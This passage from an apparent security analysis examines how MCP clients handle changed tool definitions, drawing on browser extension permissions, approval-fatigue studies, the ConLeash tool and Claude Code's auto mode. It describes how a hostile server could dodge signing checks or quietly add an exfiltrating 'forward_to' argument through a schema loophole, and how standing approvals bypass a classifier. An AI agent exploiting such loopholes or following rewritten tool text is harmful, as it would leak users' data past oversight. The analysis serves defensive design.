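No widely used client is known to have adopted ETDI. PyPI's *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security* describes version 1.0.1 of an implementation, packaged separately from the official SDK, and names no client that uses it. The implementation can connect to ordinary servers, and its sample configuration allows tools without an ETDI signature. A client would need to allow unsigned tools to be useful today, but a hostile provider can then avoid ETDI's checks by publishing unsigned tools, unless the client hides or restricts them.

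Uptake is slow because server authors gain almost nothing by signing until clients agree on a format, and only the owner of the MCP specification can create that agreement. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes a different signed document for MCP servers, argues that one vendor's signatures are useless to clients that haven't agreed on the format. The July 2026 revision didn't change this for the official registry, which verifies who published a server but doesn't require code signing or review what the server does, according to Real Python's *Python News August 2026* (2026).

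### What browsers do when an extension wants more

Browser makers have dealt with a similar problem for years, because extensions update in the background and a new version may need access that the user never granted. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, which documents the code underlying Chrome, explains that Chrome disables an extension if an update needs more permissions than the user has granted. Chrome also notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and turn the extension back on.

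Chrome compares the warnings that a user would see, not the raw lists of permissions. An extension that can already read every google.com site can add maps.google.com without a new prompt, because the old warning covered it. Access to local storage has no warning, so adding it never disables the extension. Chrome also keeps a record of permissions that an extension has dropped, so a version that takes one back doesn't trigger a new prompt. Most updates therefore go through without a prompt. This approach is close to the authority rule, and Ameur and colleagues cite it as a precedent.

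Firefox is less disruptive when a user refuses new permissions. According to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*, the browser asks before installing an extension update that needs more permissions, and if the user cancels, the previous version stays installed and keeps working. An MCP client could do the same for a local server by keeping the old package, but for a remote server it can keep only the old definition.

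Browsers ask users to approve an extension again only when its permissions grow, but even these prompts caused problems. Mozilla said in *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) that repeated prompts could overwhelm users, and that people who missed or declined a request were stuck on old versions. It responded by letting developers make more permissions optional, so that an extension asks for one only when a feature needs it. Developers can also lose users because of a prompt. In *Losing 50000 Chrome extension users*, Maddock describes adding a permission to get around Chrome's pop-up blocker, then reversing the change as users left. Users kept leaving during the 12 hours the store took to review the reversal.

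*Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (Palant, 2016) suggested that this risk was one reason so many extensions requested very broad access, because asking for too much at the start is easier than adding a permission later. The authority rule would give developers of MCP servers the same incentive, and a loophole in the rule makes broad access easy to get at the start. If a schema doesn't forbid undeclared arguments, the rule treats every possible argument as already allowed. The server can then declare `forward_to` in a later release without triggering a question, even though the declaration is what tells the model that the argument exists. Schemas allow undeclared arguments by default, so many servers would benefit from the loophole without their developers trying to use it. A client could close the loophole by treating every newly declared argument as new,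 but it would then have to ask more questions.

The comparison with browsers has limits. Chrome enforces its permissions itself, so an extension without access to browsing history can't read it. An input schema restricts only what the client sends, not what the server does with a valid call. Chrome also has a fixed list of permissions, each with a prepared warning, while an MCP server's author can invent any argument and describe it however they want. Unlike a tool's description, which can influence the model, an extension's store description doesn't affect how the browser behaves, so browser makers never needed a rule for rewritten text.

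### Approval fatigue

People who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are for routine commands that a careful reader would approve too.

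Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that leaves less room for other explanations. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

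The testers worked in a practice environment and had little to lose, which weakens the experiment. The decline over a session is more convincing than the absolute level, because the practice environment should have affected early and late prompts alike. Another weakness is that Anthropic used the result to justify making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

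Developers' accounts of their own habits are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Of the seven types in the survey, the one most often approved this way was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, at 36% of developers. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

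Fatigue also leads users to grant standing approvals that later go stale. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before a study of MCP prompts. Thirteen said they use "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. The sample was small and recruited partly through university mailing lists, but damage reports show the same behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 80 of them the user's settings had approved the action automatically. A client that asks too often about changed tools could therefore lead more users to approve everything in advance.

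Questions about changed definitions would be much rarer than the prompts in these studies, some of which appear hundreds of times a day. As a rough estimate from the *SchemaCaps* figures, a user with five servers like the third-party ones in the sample would see about eight questions a week if the client asked after any change, and between two and three if it asked only when authority might grow. A client could reduce the interruptions further by grouping the questions from one release. The phone-automation server's new arguments would then appear in one dialog instead of 37.

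Asking rarely probably isn't enough, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. What the dialog shows may matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting plans they dislike rather than plans they think are dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the differences between old and new code were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. A dialog that showed the line adding `forward_to`, as a ChatGPT Enterprise administrator should see it, would give the user something specific to judge. Nobody has yet tested such a dialog on users of a desktop or coding client.

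### Narrower approvals and automated review

A client can also limit what each approval covers, so that a tool keeps fewer permissions if its definition changes. ConLeash, a program built by Li and colleagues, does this for MCP calls. When an agent tries to search a folder, the user can approve searches in that folder instead of every future use of the search tool. ConLeash then allows similar calls and asks again only when a call goes beyond the approved limits, for example by reading another folder or sending data somewhere new.

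In the study with 16 participants, people chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, where all such approvals had limits, and in 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, after marking 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of these calls, while an "always allow" for the tool caught none. The researchers used their own definition of a limit to mark the calls, so the comparison favours their program.

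This approach delays the question from when a definition changes until the agent uses the new power. If `get_weather` gained `forward_to`, the user wouldn't be asked until the model tried to send a forecast to an outside address. That would avoid many questions about arguments the model never uses. But Li and colleagues assumed honest servers and didn't test changed definitions. ConLeash also relies on a language model to work out what each call does, which took 4.69 seconds per call in their tests, and it doesn't check whether a tool's description has been rewritten.

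Anthropic has gone further and removed most of the questions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in late October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Auto mode's classifier evaluates each call using the user's messages and the agent's actions, so it might block a call that would send a forecast to an unknown address, but it doesn't compare tool definitions. Claude Code also applies a user's saved permission rules before the classifier runs, except for rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. If a user once clicked "always allow" for get_weather, that rule would presumably still apply after the tool changed, and calls to it would skip the classifier.
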